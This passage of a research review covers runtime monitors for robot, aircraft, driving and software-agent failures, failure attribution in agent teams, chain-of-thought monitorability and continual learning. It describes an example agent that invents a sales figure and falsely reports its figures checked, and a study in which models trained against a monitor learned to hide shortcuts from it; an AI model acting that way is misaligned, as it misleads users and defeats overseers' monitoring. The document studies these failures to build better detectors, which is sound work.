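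*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores that take little computation, and it needs no examples of failed runs. One score measures how far the model's last-layer features lie from their usual values, and the other measures the consistency of plans the robot has already made. When a robot freezes, its plans may be consistent while the model's features are unusual, so one score can catch a failure that the other misses. In simulated and real tasks, the combination often did better than monitors that need far more computation.

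*Foresight* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts in compressed form what the camera will show after a planned movement. A detector then checks these predictions for signs of failure. The method doesn't need access to the internals of the robot's own model, and it was most useful in longer tasks. Running the world model takes time, so the method is less suitable for robots that have to react quickly. The researchers also warn that the false alarm guarantee holds only if the calibration runs match the conditions of use.

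*SAFECAST* (2026) addresses that mismatch by adding deliberately altered cases to both training and calibration. The threshold can then account for a moved camera or a new object, but only if the added cases include a similar alteration.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it detects a model's wrong answers. Many monitors rely on the assumption that a model is likely to be wrong when its input is unusual, but the group argued that a model can handle many unusual inputs correctly and fail on ordinary ones. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues repeat this argument in their 2024 survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They still recommend testing monitors on each kind of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect errors well under one condition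 and badly under another.

Their examples show why both matter. If a dog crosses the road, a model with no category for dogs cannot classify it correctly, so the unusual input is itself the problem. A pedestrian in winter clothes may be unusual for a model trained on summer images, but the model may still recognise the person, in which case an alarm would stop the car unnecessarily.

An aircraft experiment measured this difference. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. On 20% of the test images, the network missed the runway, drew its outline too inaccurately or reported a runway where there was none.

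Dario and colleagues tested three monitors, alone and together. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the system's design limits. Another compares four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, with their usual ranges in the training data. The third compares the network's internal activations with their ranges in correct detections. They report the results as shares of all images, which convert into the following rates.

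| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activations | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal detection and false alarm rates, and the first two monitors' rates are nearly equal. The network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the position limits, hardly more than the 20% for all images. Only the monitor that uses the network's activations was clearly better than chance.

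Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But together they also reject 41% of all images, and the network is still wrong on 18% of the images they accept. A rejection by the position monitor can be justified even when the network would have been right, because that monitor is meant to keep the system within its intended limits. Even so, Dario and colleagues consider the number of needless rejections too high for safety-critical use.

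In a second test, they added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images at three strengths. The image-property monitor caught far more errors on these images, largely because it rejected almost all of them. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71%. With one type of blur at medium strength, it did worse than chance, catching 16% of the errors and wrongly rejecting 22% of the images the network got right.

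The activation monitor performed poorly in the heaviest noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images. It caught 6% of those errors and rejected 46% of the correct images. A likely reason is that it checks the activations behind each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to check when the network detects none.

Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejections of corrupted images because such images are rare in practice and the intended landing conditions exclude fog. They recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first and using the activation monitor on the rest. This approach is sensible when a safe alternative exists, such as handing control to a pilot. For a driverless taxi, stopping whenever there is fog would be a much bigger problem, and stopping suddenly has its own risks.

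### Monitors for driving

Research on driving still concentrates on unusual inputs. Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 monitors for perception networks. Only three look for the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs, while most of the others look for unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks. Half of the 16 were tested at least partly on handwritten digits or on tiny photographs of things like frogs and ships, and the rest on street scenes or traffic signs.

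One of the three looks for objects that a lidar-based detector has missed, which is among the most dangerous errors a car can make. It uses activation patterns from several layers of the detector. The earlier layers were more useful than the last one, perhaps because traces of an object can disappear on the way through the network. SAFE uses only the last layer and leaves combining several layers to future work.

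Tests on recorded images can measure how many missed objects a monitor finds, but not how many of those misses are dangerous, because the car may detect the object in the next image, before it needs to react. They also don't show whether the car would have braked in time after an alarm. Measuring that requires a car that responds to the alarm, in a simulator or on a track, as in the Simplex tests with missed obstacles.

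### How the tests differ from use

The robots in these experiments fail far more often than a robot in actual use would. Half of SAFE's real runs were failures by design, so a much larger share of the alarms is correct than it would be in deployment. SAFE's researchers also left out picking up a Coke can, which succeeded 98% of the time, and Xu and colleagues left out a lifting task with a 100% success rate. These omissions are understandable, because a reliable robot fails too rarely for a detection rate to be measured, but they remove the tasks on which the robots performed most like a finished product.

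The researchers also chose the disturbances themselves, such as a towel pulled out of place or a camera moved by exactly 10 cm. These events are plausible and easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence of how often a monitor would detect a slowly loosening joint or a situation that nobody thought of staging. SAFE's researchers used the same runs to choose the monitor's settings and to calibrate its threshold, so scores on those runs may be a little better than on new runs, even of the same tasks.

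In the SAFE experiments, nobody intervened during the runs, and the researchers labelled the videos after all the runs were complete. An alarm therefore could not prevent a failure or interrupt a robot that was about to recover on its own, which SAFE notes that a frozen robot sometimes does. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, alarms stopped the arm. Such a test measures whether the warning comes early enough to be useful, and it can also show how many runs would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped them.

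## Experiments on error detectors for software agents

A software agent's trace consists mostly of text: the request, the agent's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a database or a search engine, and the results. People and language models can read it directly, but errors in it are harder to notice than physical errors such as dropping a cup. A wrong number in a spreadsheet looks like any other number, and each later step may process it correctly. The agent may also report success, and then nobody has a reason to look for a failure.

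### A tool returns nothing

Suppose a company asks an agent which of its three shops sold the most bicycles in March. Somebody has renamed shop C's table in the database, and queries to the old name return an empty list instead of an error message.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query sales at shop A | 412 |
| 2 | Query sales at shop B | 388 |
| 3 | Query sales at shop C under the old name | empty list |
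| 4 | Enter 412, 388 and 400 in a spreadsheet | saved |
| 5 | Calculate the total | 1,200 |
| 6 | Draw a bar chart | saved |
| 7 | Report that shop A sold the most and that all figures are checked | run ends |

Shop C had sold 530, but the agent made up the figure of 400 at step 4. Steps 5 and 6 are correct given the numbers in the spreadsheet.

The simplest monitor is a fixed check, a few lines of code that run after each tool call and take less than a millisecond. A check that stops the agent after any empty result would catch the error in this run at step 3, but it would stop the agent needlessly if the result was empty because shop C had been closed in March. Another check could require every number in the spreadsheet to match a query result. It would flag the 400, but also any figure that the agent had properly rounded. It would also miss a real figure taken from the wrong month.

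A second language model can judge the trace instead. If it reads the trace after every step, it can raise an alarm before the report goes out, but it has to reread all the earlier steps each time. Over 100 steps of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 5,050 steps instead of 100, unless the system stores its computations on the earlier text. Reading the whole trace once at the end takes less computation and lets the model use later steps to judge earlier ones, but the company has already received the wrong report by then.

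A classifier on internal activations works much like SAFE does for robots, and it can be as simple as a weighted sum. A weighted sum of 4,000 activations takes 4,000 multiplications, while a model with seven billion weights needs about seven billion to produce a word or part of a word. The classifier therefore adds almost no computation or delay. But users of a commercial model usually cannot access its activations.

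Temporal rules can cover several steps. For example, a rule can forbid the agent to report after an empty result until a later query has succeeded or the agent has told the user what is missing. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives two traces that end in the same answer, although only one agent searched and read the files first. A check of the answer alone would pass both. Tracking a rule takes little computation, but the monitor has to recognise the events in it. Code can recognise an empty list, but deciding whether the agent has told the user what is missing usually takes a language model. Basic temporal logic cannot express some requirements that involve counting. *SoK* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the false alarm rate over a rolling window.

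### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution is the task of finding which step of a failed run developers should correct. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. Its data set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents that had to answer questions by searching the web and reading files. An algorithm generated all the teams except Magentic-One, a team of five agents that its developers designed by hand.

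The target is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts identified it by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. At first they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion. The bicycle run shows why identifying the decisive error is difficult. Most people would blame step 4, but querying the right table at the earlier step 3 would also have saved the run. Whether the query the agent actually made at step 3 was a mistake depends on whether the agent could have known about the new name.

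The judge, GPT-4o, read each log in one of three ways: all at once, step by step until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the error. The table gives the results when the judge did not have the correct answer to the original question, as would be the case in operation. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One | Tokens per Magentic-One run |
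|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% | – |
| All at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% | 17,000 |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% | 88,000 |
| Halving | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% | 35,000 |

On the generated teams, whose runs had at most ten steps, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing. With the correct answer available, the step-by-step and halving methods reached about 25%. Magentic-One's runs had up to 130 steps, and accuracy on the longest was close to zero. In a combination of two methods, the judge first chose an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps. This combination found the right step in 12% of Magentic-One's runs but used 149,000 tokens per run.

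The verdicts were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in Magentic-One. A developer could therefore learn which agent to work on first, even though the methods usually identified the wrong step in single runs.

### Where the scores stand

Newer methods trace how information passes between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw a graph of which steps use which earlier results. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and judges whether correcting each step would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares it with a second ranking and overlooks *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the team reports five shared films instead of six. The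 table at step 12 is correct and step 19 only repeats the count, so the method attributes the failure to step 16.

Every method in the following results uses the same language model, GLM-5.2. ErrorProbe, which works backwards from visible symptoms, was the best of the seven earlier methods in the first column. Who&When Pro is a newer data set.

| Method | Right step, Who&When | Within three steps, Who&When | Right step, Who&When Pro |
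|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 18% | 69% | 70% |
| Step by step | 27% | 61% | 69% |
| Halving | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| ErrorProbe | 44% | 65% | 70% |
| DeFA | 53% | 72% | 80% |

With two other models, DeFA reached 49% and 50% on Who&When, while reading the whole run at once reached 15% and 16%. The gains since 2025 therefore come mainly from the procedure, not from better models. If an answer within three steps of the correct one also counts, DeFA's lead almost disappears, and with one of the models, reading the whole run at once did better. However, that measure is lenient because most runs have ten steps or fewer.

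Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also claim the best step accuracy on Who&When. Their method traces errors in a similar way but also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. They report a gain of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best result on Magentic-One's runs, which is only two of the 58 runs. Deng and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better.

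Who&When Pro has far more data than Who&When, and its labels are more certain. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Researchers therefore know where each error is without anyone having to label it. Even the simplest method finds about 70% of these errors, compared with less than 20% on Who&When. Inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones, and some of Who&When's labels may be wrong. Either way, a high score on inserted errors is a poor guide to performance on natural failures. On Pro, DeFA still named the right type of error in only 34 to 41% of runs, depending on the model.

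A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent, such as misreading a web page in the same way, and so miss the error. This could have happened in Who&When, where GPT-4o powered both the generated teams and the original judge. The three models in Deng and colleagues' tests come from other developers, yet they also scored poorly when given the whole trace at once. This suggests that shared mistakes are not the main cause of the low scores, though none of these studies compared judges related and unrelated to the agent's model on the same errors.

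### What kinds of errors agent teams make

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published by Mert Cemri and colleagues in 2025, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. Experts developed it from more than 200 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% of failures were problems with the specification, such as ignoring instructions; 37% were misalignment between agents, such as withholding information; and 21% were verification problems, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. A language model later applied the types to a larger collection. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives its size as 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams.

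The types help a developer decide where to put a check. In the bicycle run, the agent's claim to have checked all figures would fall under missing or incomplete verification, and comparing the report with the query results would address it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case in a forecasting experiment. The agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

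The shares depend on the systems under study. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own traces, the most common types were repeated steps, at 16%, and actions that contradicted the agent's stated reasoning, at 13%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces come from teams with a shared coordinator and workspace. The list therefore lacks some failures of agents that belong to different owners and keep their data private. Cemri and colleagues concluded, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better models alone would not remove all these failures. Their traces date from 2025 or earlier, so this remains a prediction about later models.

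### Raising the alarm during the task

Failure attribution is applied to runs already known to have failed. A monitor that works during the run must also detect whether anything is wrong. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion weights to do this. After each step, the model reads the trace so far and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm that identifies the wrong step and the responsible agent.

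The researchers collected 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs in mathematics, programming and research tasks such as answering questions from web sources. They inserted the error themselves in most of the mathematics failures and all the programming failures. Most of the research failures were natural. To label these, the researchers used five calls to GPT-5.4 to propose a decisive step and three more to check each proposal. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller related model, so both models could have overlooked the same errors.

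Training began with pairs of traces, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. The model was trained to answer "continue" to the first and raise an alarm at the second. In a second stage, it received a higher reward the closer its answer was to the actual step of the error. The test used 169 successful and 163 failed runs from outside the training data. The other models received only instructions.

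| Monitor | False alarm rate | Right step in failed runs | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2% | 60% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 54% | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 33% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 38% | 3.6 |

AgentForesight scored 66 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47 on a combined measure that penalises both misses and wrong locations. Most of AgentForesight's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. If 5% of runs fail, about 63% of its alarms would be real, compared with 10% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. However, AgentForesight raised an alarm in only about 77% of the failed runs, while the published scores imply about 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Judging a 12-step run takes AgentForesight 12 seconds, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about five minutes and costs under four cents.

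The advantage was much smaller on research tasks, where AgentForesight scored 49 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 42. In mathematics and programming, where most of the errors were inserted, AgentForesight scored 77 and 79. It may have learned to recognise the researchers' way of inserting errors as well as errors in general.

The scores also don't measure detection delay. They compare the step that the monitor identifies with the true error step, so an alarm at step 9 that correctly identifies step 3 counts as exact, although six more steps have run. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report 58% step accuracy for AgentForesight on Who&When, against 38% for GPT-4.1. The percentages in this comparison do not all fit the same number of runs. AgentForesight's match 15 correct answers out of 26, and those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash match 16 out of 43. If the researchers scored each model only on the runs it flagged,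 AgentForesight raised fewer alarms than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but did not locate more errors.

AgentForesight raised one false alarm over a mistake that an agent was about to correct. A checking agent rejected the correct answer to an algebra problem, and AgentForesight raised the alarm before the agent recalculated and accepted the answer. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) deals with such cases in training by treating a run as failing only from the first serious error that the agent does not correct.

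### Combining written rules with a language model

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model answers simple questions at each step, such as whether the agent has just loaded package 1. A program then uses the answers to update a rule written in temporal logic. For instance, the rule "deliver package 1 before package 3" is satisfied if package 1 arrives first and violated if package 3 does.

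The researchers compared this method with language models that read the log and the rules in ordinary English. The logs came from agents that planned deliveries, cooked in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments. Even small models that only recognised events did at least as well as the largest models that judged the whole log. Giving the judges a perfect list of events at every step did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the order of events.

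A further test used artificial logs of random shapes and animals, with a rule that one event must occur at some point after another. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about ten steps apart, and at longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this rule even over 1,000 steps, but became less accurate with longer gaps when the rule was more complex. The models had to answer without tools. A judge that could write and run a short program to check the order might do much better, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest studying such monitors next.

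Their monitor can also act before a violation. It has the agent generate several continuations, each three steps long, and counts how many break a rule. If too many do, the system chooses the best of five new outputs, reminds the agent of the rule, or hands the step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and task, at least one of these responses reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. However, generating continuations at every step multiplies the computation.

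The reference verdicts in these tests came from running the same rule program on perfect event labels. The experiments therefore show how well a language model can supply the labels, but not whether the rules cover what matters.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning in text, before they act. The monitorability of this text is how well a reader can predict the model's actions from it, including its errors. If the agent in the bicycle example writes "no data for shop C, so I'll use a typical value", a reader can predict the error before step 4. If it only lists three sales figures, the reader has to compare them with the query results to find the invented figure.

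In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure monitorability by legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A language model rates both. They first tested the ratings on reasoning they had deliberately made worse, then applied them to several leading models, which scored high on difficult problems. High coverage shows that the written reasoning could lead to the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model reached the answer that way.

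OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations test more directly what a reader can predict from a model's reasoning. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. Others test whether a monitor can tell which of several routes the model took to a solution, or whether the finished work has a certain property, such as passing code tests by a shortcut. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

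Researchers disagree about how long models' written reasoning will remain useful for monitoring. Some argue that it will last because a model cannot solve a hard problem entirely internally and has to write down intermediate results. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models may write out their reasoning partly out of a tendency that further training could change. It also points to designs that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which leaves much less to read. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor approves can teach it to hide its shortcuts while still taking them.

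The measurements so far support the optimists about existing models, but they cannot show whether the same will hold for new designs or training methods. The argument from necessity also applies only to work that a model cannot do internally. Making up a plausible sales figure takes no intermediate steps, so a model that writes out every difficult calculation could still invent one without any sign of it in the written reasoning.

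## Experiments on correcting errors by continual learning

After a detector or a person finds an error, developers can change the model's weights, the system's memory, or the prompts and tools around the model. A change to the weights can carry over to situations that nobody recorded, but it can also damage other skills. A note in memory or a line in a prompt is easier to inspect and delete than a change to the weights. In most of the robot experiments, researchers change the weights.

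### Networks that stop learning

A network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it already had. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024) measured it by training a network on a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, and the network was scored only on the current one. With ordinary training, accuracy in one setting fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

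A new network starts with small random weights, so its units respond to the input in many different ways. Long training reduces this variety. Some units come to output zero for every input, and they stay that way because training adjusts a unit's incoming weights only when the unit is active. Some weights also grow so large that a training step hardly changes their effect.

Dohare and colleagues tested a remedy called continual backpropagation, which tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer and regularly replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful units with new random ones. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so at first they do not affect the network's output. With this method the network kept learning through thousands of tasks. Penalising large weights also helped, but neither remedy is designed to protect old skills.

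Most of the 2026 robot studies start from large pretrained models and update them at most ten times, which is too few to show whether such models eventually decline in the same way.

### Turning failures into practice

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, correct a robot arm by letting it practise in simulated copies of its own failures. The arm runs π0.5, the same model as in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. One round of correction has five steps:

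1. The robot attempts its tasks, and a program separates failures from successes.
2. A language model, GPT-5.5, examines frames from two cameras and identifies the earliest mistake and its probable cause, such as an object's position or the lighting.
3. Software rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies the suspected cause while keeping unrelated conditions fixed.
4. The robot's model trains on successful simulated runs, which software adapts from earlier real ones, together with the original real recordings. It then practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning.
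5. The robot tries the tasks again, and any new failures start the next round.

The diagnosis agreed with human labels in 69 of 80 runs on the first attempt. The software also tests the simulated copy by running the old model in it. If the model succeeds in more than 70% of attempts, the copy does not reproduce the weakness, and the software repeats the diagnosis and reconstruction.

Yu and colleagues tested a robot on four tasks under the conditions in which it had been failing, with 20 trials per task. Simulated practice targeting the diagnosed causes of failure raised the success rate from 26% to 90%. Spending an hour per task collecting new human demonstrations raised it to 71%, and simulated practice with broad random variation raised it to 78%. In the drawer task, when the drawer stood at an unfamiliar angle, the original model failed all 20 trials, while the corrected model succeeded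 in 17.

A separate experiment followed two tasks through two rounds.

| Task | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit into basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Cup on coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | 92.5% |

After the first round, the average success rate had risen by 12.5 percentage points, but the rate on the cup task had fallen from 60% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single targeted update may expose or introduce failures that its training data do not cover. This is plausible, but the drop is only two cups in 20 trials. A robot with an unchanged success rate of 60% would succeed in ten or fewer of 20 trials about a quarter of the time. The later rise to 90% is too large to attribute to chance.

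In a longer test, three rounds raised the success rate at stacking bowls from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. The last increase was only one more success in 20 attempts.

To measure forgetting, the researchers left the original real recordings out of the training. Without them, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials under the original conditions instead of 94%, and in 86% under the failure conditions instead of 90%. They conclude that real data mainly prevent forgetting. The comparison rests on seven fewer successes out of 80 under the original conditions and three fewer under the failure conditions. Even without the real data, the robot did better under the original conditions than before the correction, when it had succeeded in 62.5% of trials, so the experiment shows a smaller gain rather than the loss of a skill.

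The simulator is more useful for practice than for approving an update. Across 24 trained models, success in simulation correlated with success in reality at 0.76, but one model hung a cup on a rack in 80% of real trials and only 20% of simulated ones. All the tasks took place on a table, mostly with rigid objects, and every experiment used the same random seed.

### A second skill that damages the first

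*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses an alarm to detect when a robot needs help. The controller starts from a random movement and improves it in steps, each of which should raise a learned score. The controller also learns from demonstrations how fast the score should rise. If the actual rise differs too much from the expected one for three plans in a row, the robot stops and an expert completes the task. The recording of the expert's intervention is added to the training data, as in DAgger.

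A two-armed robot had to stack three coloured blocks. It began with 18 demonstrations and a success rate of 0%. Five rounds of six rescues each raised the rate to 96.7%, averaged over three repetitions. When skilled operators decided when to step in, the same number of rescues raised it to 58.3%. In the examples shown, operators wanted to interrupt a robot that went on to recover, or waited while it headed for a failure that the alarm had already flagged.

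In each of these rounds, the researchers went back to the same starting model and trained it on all the data so far, instead of continuing to update one set of weights. This prevents damage from building up over repeated updates, but the amount of training grows with the data. Progress was uneven. In one repetition, the success rate fell from 60% to 50% in the fourth round and then rose to 100% in the fifth.

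The forgetting appeared when the robot had to learn to stack cups as well. The cups stood in a row like the blocks, with a green one as the base and a blue one to place first.

| Training data | Blocks | Cups |
|---|---|---|
| 48 block demonstrations | 96.7% | 0% |
| 6 cup rescues added | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| 12 more rescues, collected after alarms | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 12 more complete demonstrations instead | 81.7% | 60.0% |

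Block stacking fell to 60% even though all 48 block demonstrations were still in the training set and made up 89% of it, so keeping the old data was not enough. Performance recovered with 12 new recordings, six for each task, which the expert made when the alarm stopped the robot. Twelve ordinary full-length demonstrations helped less in all three repetitions, perhaps because much of each one showed steps that the robot could already do.

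Zhang and colleagues did not test a version trained longer on only the existing data, so the experiment does not show how much of the recovery required new recordings. Somebody also had to have the robot stack blocks again to discover that it had become worse at the task.

The alarm missed two of the 44 failed runs reviewed. In both, the robot folded a garment too far upwards. This mistake would never lead to a rescue, because the alarm does not catch it.

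### Replay against sequential fine-tuning

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, compared replay with sequential fine-tuning, which trains a model on each new task in turn without any old data. They used a world action model, which predicts both the robot's movements and what the camera will show. The model learned ten simulated tasks one after another from each of four LIBERO suites. After each task, the researchers tested the model on all the tasks learned so far, with 50 trials per task.

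| Training method | Success just after learning a task | Average success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 94.4% | 12.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 95.0% | 13.3% |
| Replay of 20 real runs per old task | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Replay of uncorrected generated runs | 89.1% | 70.4% |
| Replay of corrected generated runs | 94.7% | 92.7% |

After sequential fine-tuning, the model could do little besides its latest task. A model that could do only that task would average about 9% at the end. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, made almost no difference. Replaying 20 of the original 50 runs per task nearly eliminated forgetting.

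Developers who receive a finished model often do not receive its training data, so Fang and colleagues had the model generate its own. Given only the instruction for an old task, it produced a video of the task and the accompanying movements. However, the model kept moving after it had finished, and the movements gradually stopped matching the video. To correct the first problem, a language model found the point where each task was complete and cut off the rest. To correct the second, software simulated the robot alone, compared its motion with the video, and kept the best-matching 20 of 40 runs. In one suite, removing either correction lowered final success by 13 to 23 percentage points.

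A real robot arm gave similar results on five sandwich-making tasks that differed only in the filling. The final average share of steps completed per trial was 28.5% with sequential fine-tuning, 91.8% with real replay and 89.5% with corrected generated replay. Both kinds of replay made the robot four or five percentage points worse at learning new tasks.

To examine what the model forgets, Fang and colleagues also showed it real images from an old task and executed the movements it predicted. Sequential fine-tuning on one further task cut success in this test to 8% of its original level, while the model's image-prediction score stayed at 78% of its original level. The different scales of the two scores limit this comparison, but the generated videos also looked right. A model can thus produce a convincing video of a task it can no longer perform, so testing only the predicted images would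 miss the regression.

### Which old examples protect a skill

A random sample of old data protects some skills much better than others. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced more than half of all forgetting in one LIBERO suite to two of the ten tasks. One of these was to put cream cheese in a bowl. When the robot later learned to put the bowl on a plate, it began to reach for the bowl instead of the cheese, and success at the cheese task fell by 24 percentage points on average. The network represents the cheese and plate tasks similarly, but they need different movements.

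The researchers call the old examples that prevent such confusion memory anchors. They look for moments in the new data that the old model represents much like an old task but for which it would choose a different movement, then retrieve the most similar moments from the old data as anchors. Forgetting was more than 4.5 times as high when they removed the top 10% of these anchors and drew a random sample of 1,000 moments from the rest. When they reserved a tenth of a small sample for anchors, forgetting fell by 63% in the task pairs that conflicted most.

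They repeated the comparison on a real robot with three jars of the same shape. One lid turned anticlockwise, one turned clockwise and one lifted straight off. After the robot had learned all three in turn, its overall success was 1.7 times as high with anchors as with random replay. A random sample large enough to preserve the robot's ability to open the first jar prevented it from learning the second properly. Du and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, but competition between old and new examples is a more likely cause than the slow deterioration that Dohare and colleagues measured.

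### When pretrained models forget

Huihan Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic result in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models Are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). With simple replay, large pretrained robot models forgot much less than small models trained from scratch, and sometimes hardly at all. Du and colleagues agree that forgetting is close to zero when the replay sample is large, but they found that with small samples the large pretrained models forgot more than the small ones. With a replay sample of 1,000 moments, π0.5 lost an average of 12 percentage points on old tasks, while a small model trained from scratch lost 5. With 1% of the old data, π0.5 lost 45 points and the small model lost 18.

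The amount of replay, the starting model and the similarity of the tasks all differ between the studies.

| Study | Pretrained model | Old data in training | Tasks | Average loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | World action model | None | Four mixed suites | 80 points |
| Fang and colleagues | World action model | 20 runs per task | Four mixed suites | About 0 |
| Du and colleagues | π0.5 | 1% | Same scene and objects | 45 points |
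| Du and colleagues | π0.5 | 1,000 moments | Same scene and objects | 12 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Galaxea G0.5 | All 48 demonstrations | Very similar layouts | 37 points |

The effect of replay is the clearest, because Fang and colleagues varied it while keeping the model and tasks the same. Their model was also pretrained, so pretraining alone does not prevent forgetting. Task similarity probably explains why the block-stacking robot forgot despite full replay, although the small number of demonstrations may have contributed. The effect of model size is the least certain, because the large and small models in these experiments also differ in design and pretraining.

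Some of the lost skill may remain in the weights. Liu and colleagues found that a pretrained model can regain a seemingly forgotten task with little further training, and the rapid recovery of block stacking fits that finding. However, a robot in use still lacks the skill until someone retrains it.

### Reinforcement learning and self-distillation in language models

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote, while reinforcement learning teaches it from its own successful answers. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues trained models by both methods on tasks such as mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated skills. The models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less than fine-tuned models that did equally well on the new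 task.

The researchers attribute this to how far training moves the model from its old behaviour. Many different sets of answers can solve a new task. Reinforcement learning selects from answers the model already gives fairly often, so it tends to find a solution close to the old behaviour. Supervised training uses answers from elsewhere, which may be equally correct but far from anything the model would have produced. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well under both methods. In a small image experiment, a model trained with supervision on correct answers chosen to minimise this divergence forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from staying close to the old model, which does not require rewards.

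*Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Howard Chen and colleagues, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning and attributed it to training on the model's own answers. Generating these answers only at the start of each pass through the data gave much of the benefit with less computation. For robots, Du and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which vision-language-action models also resisted forgetting under reinforcement learning.

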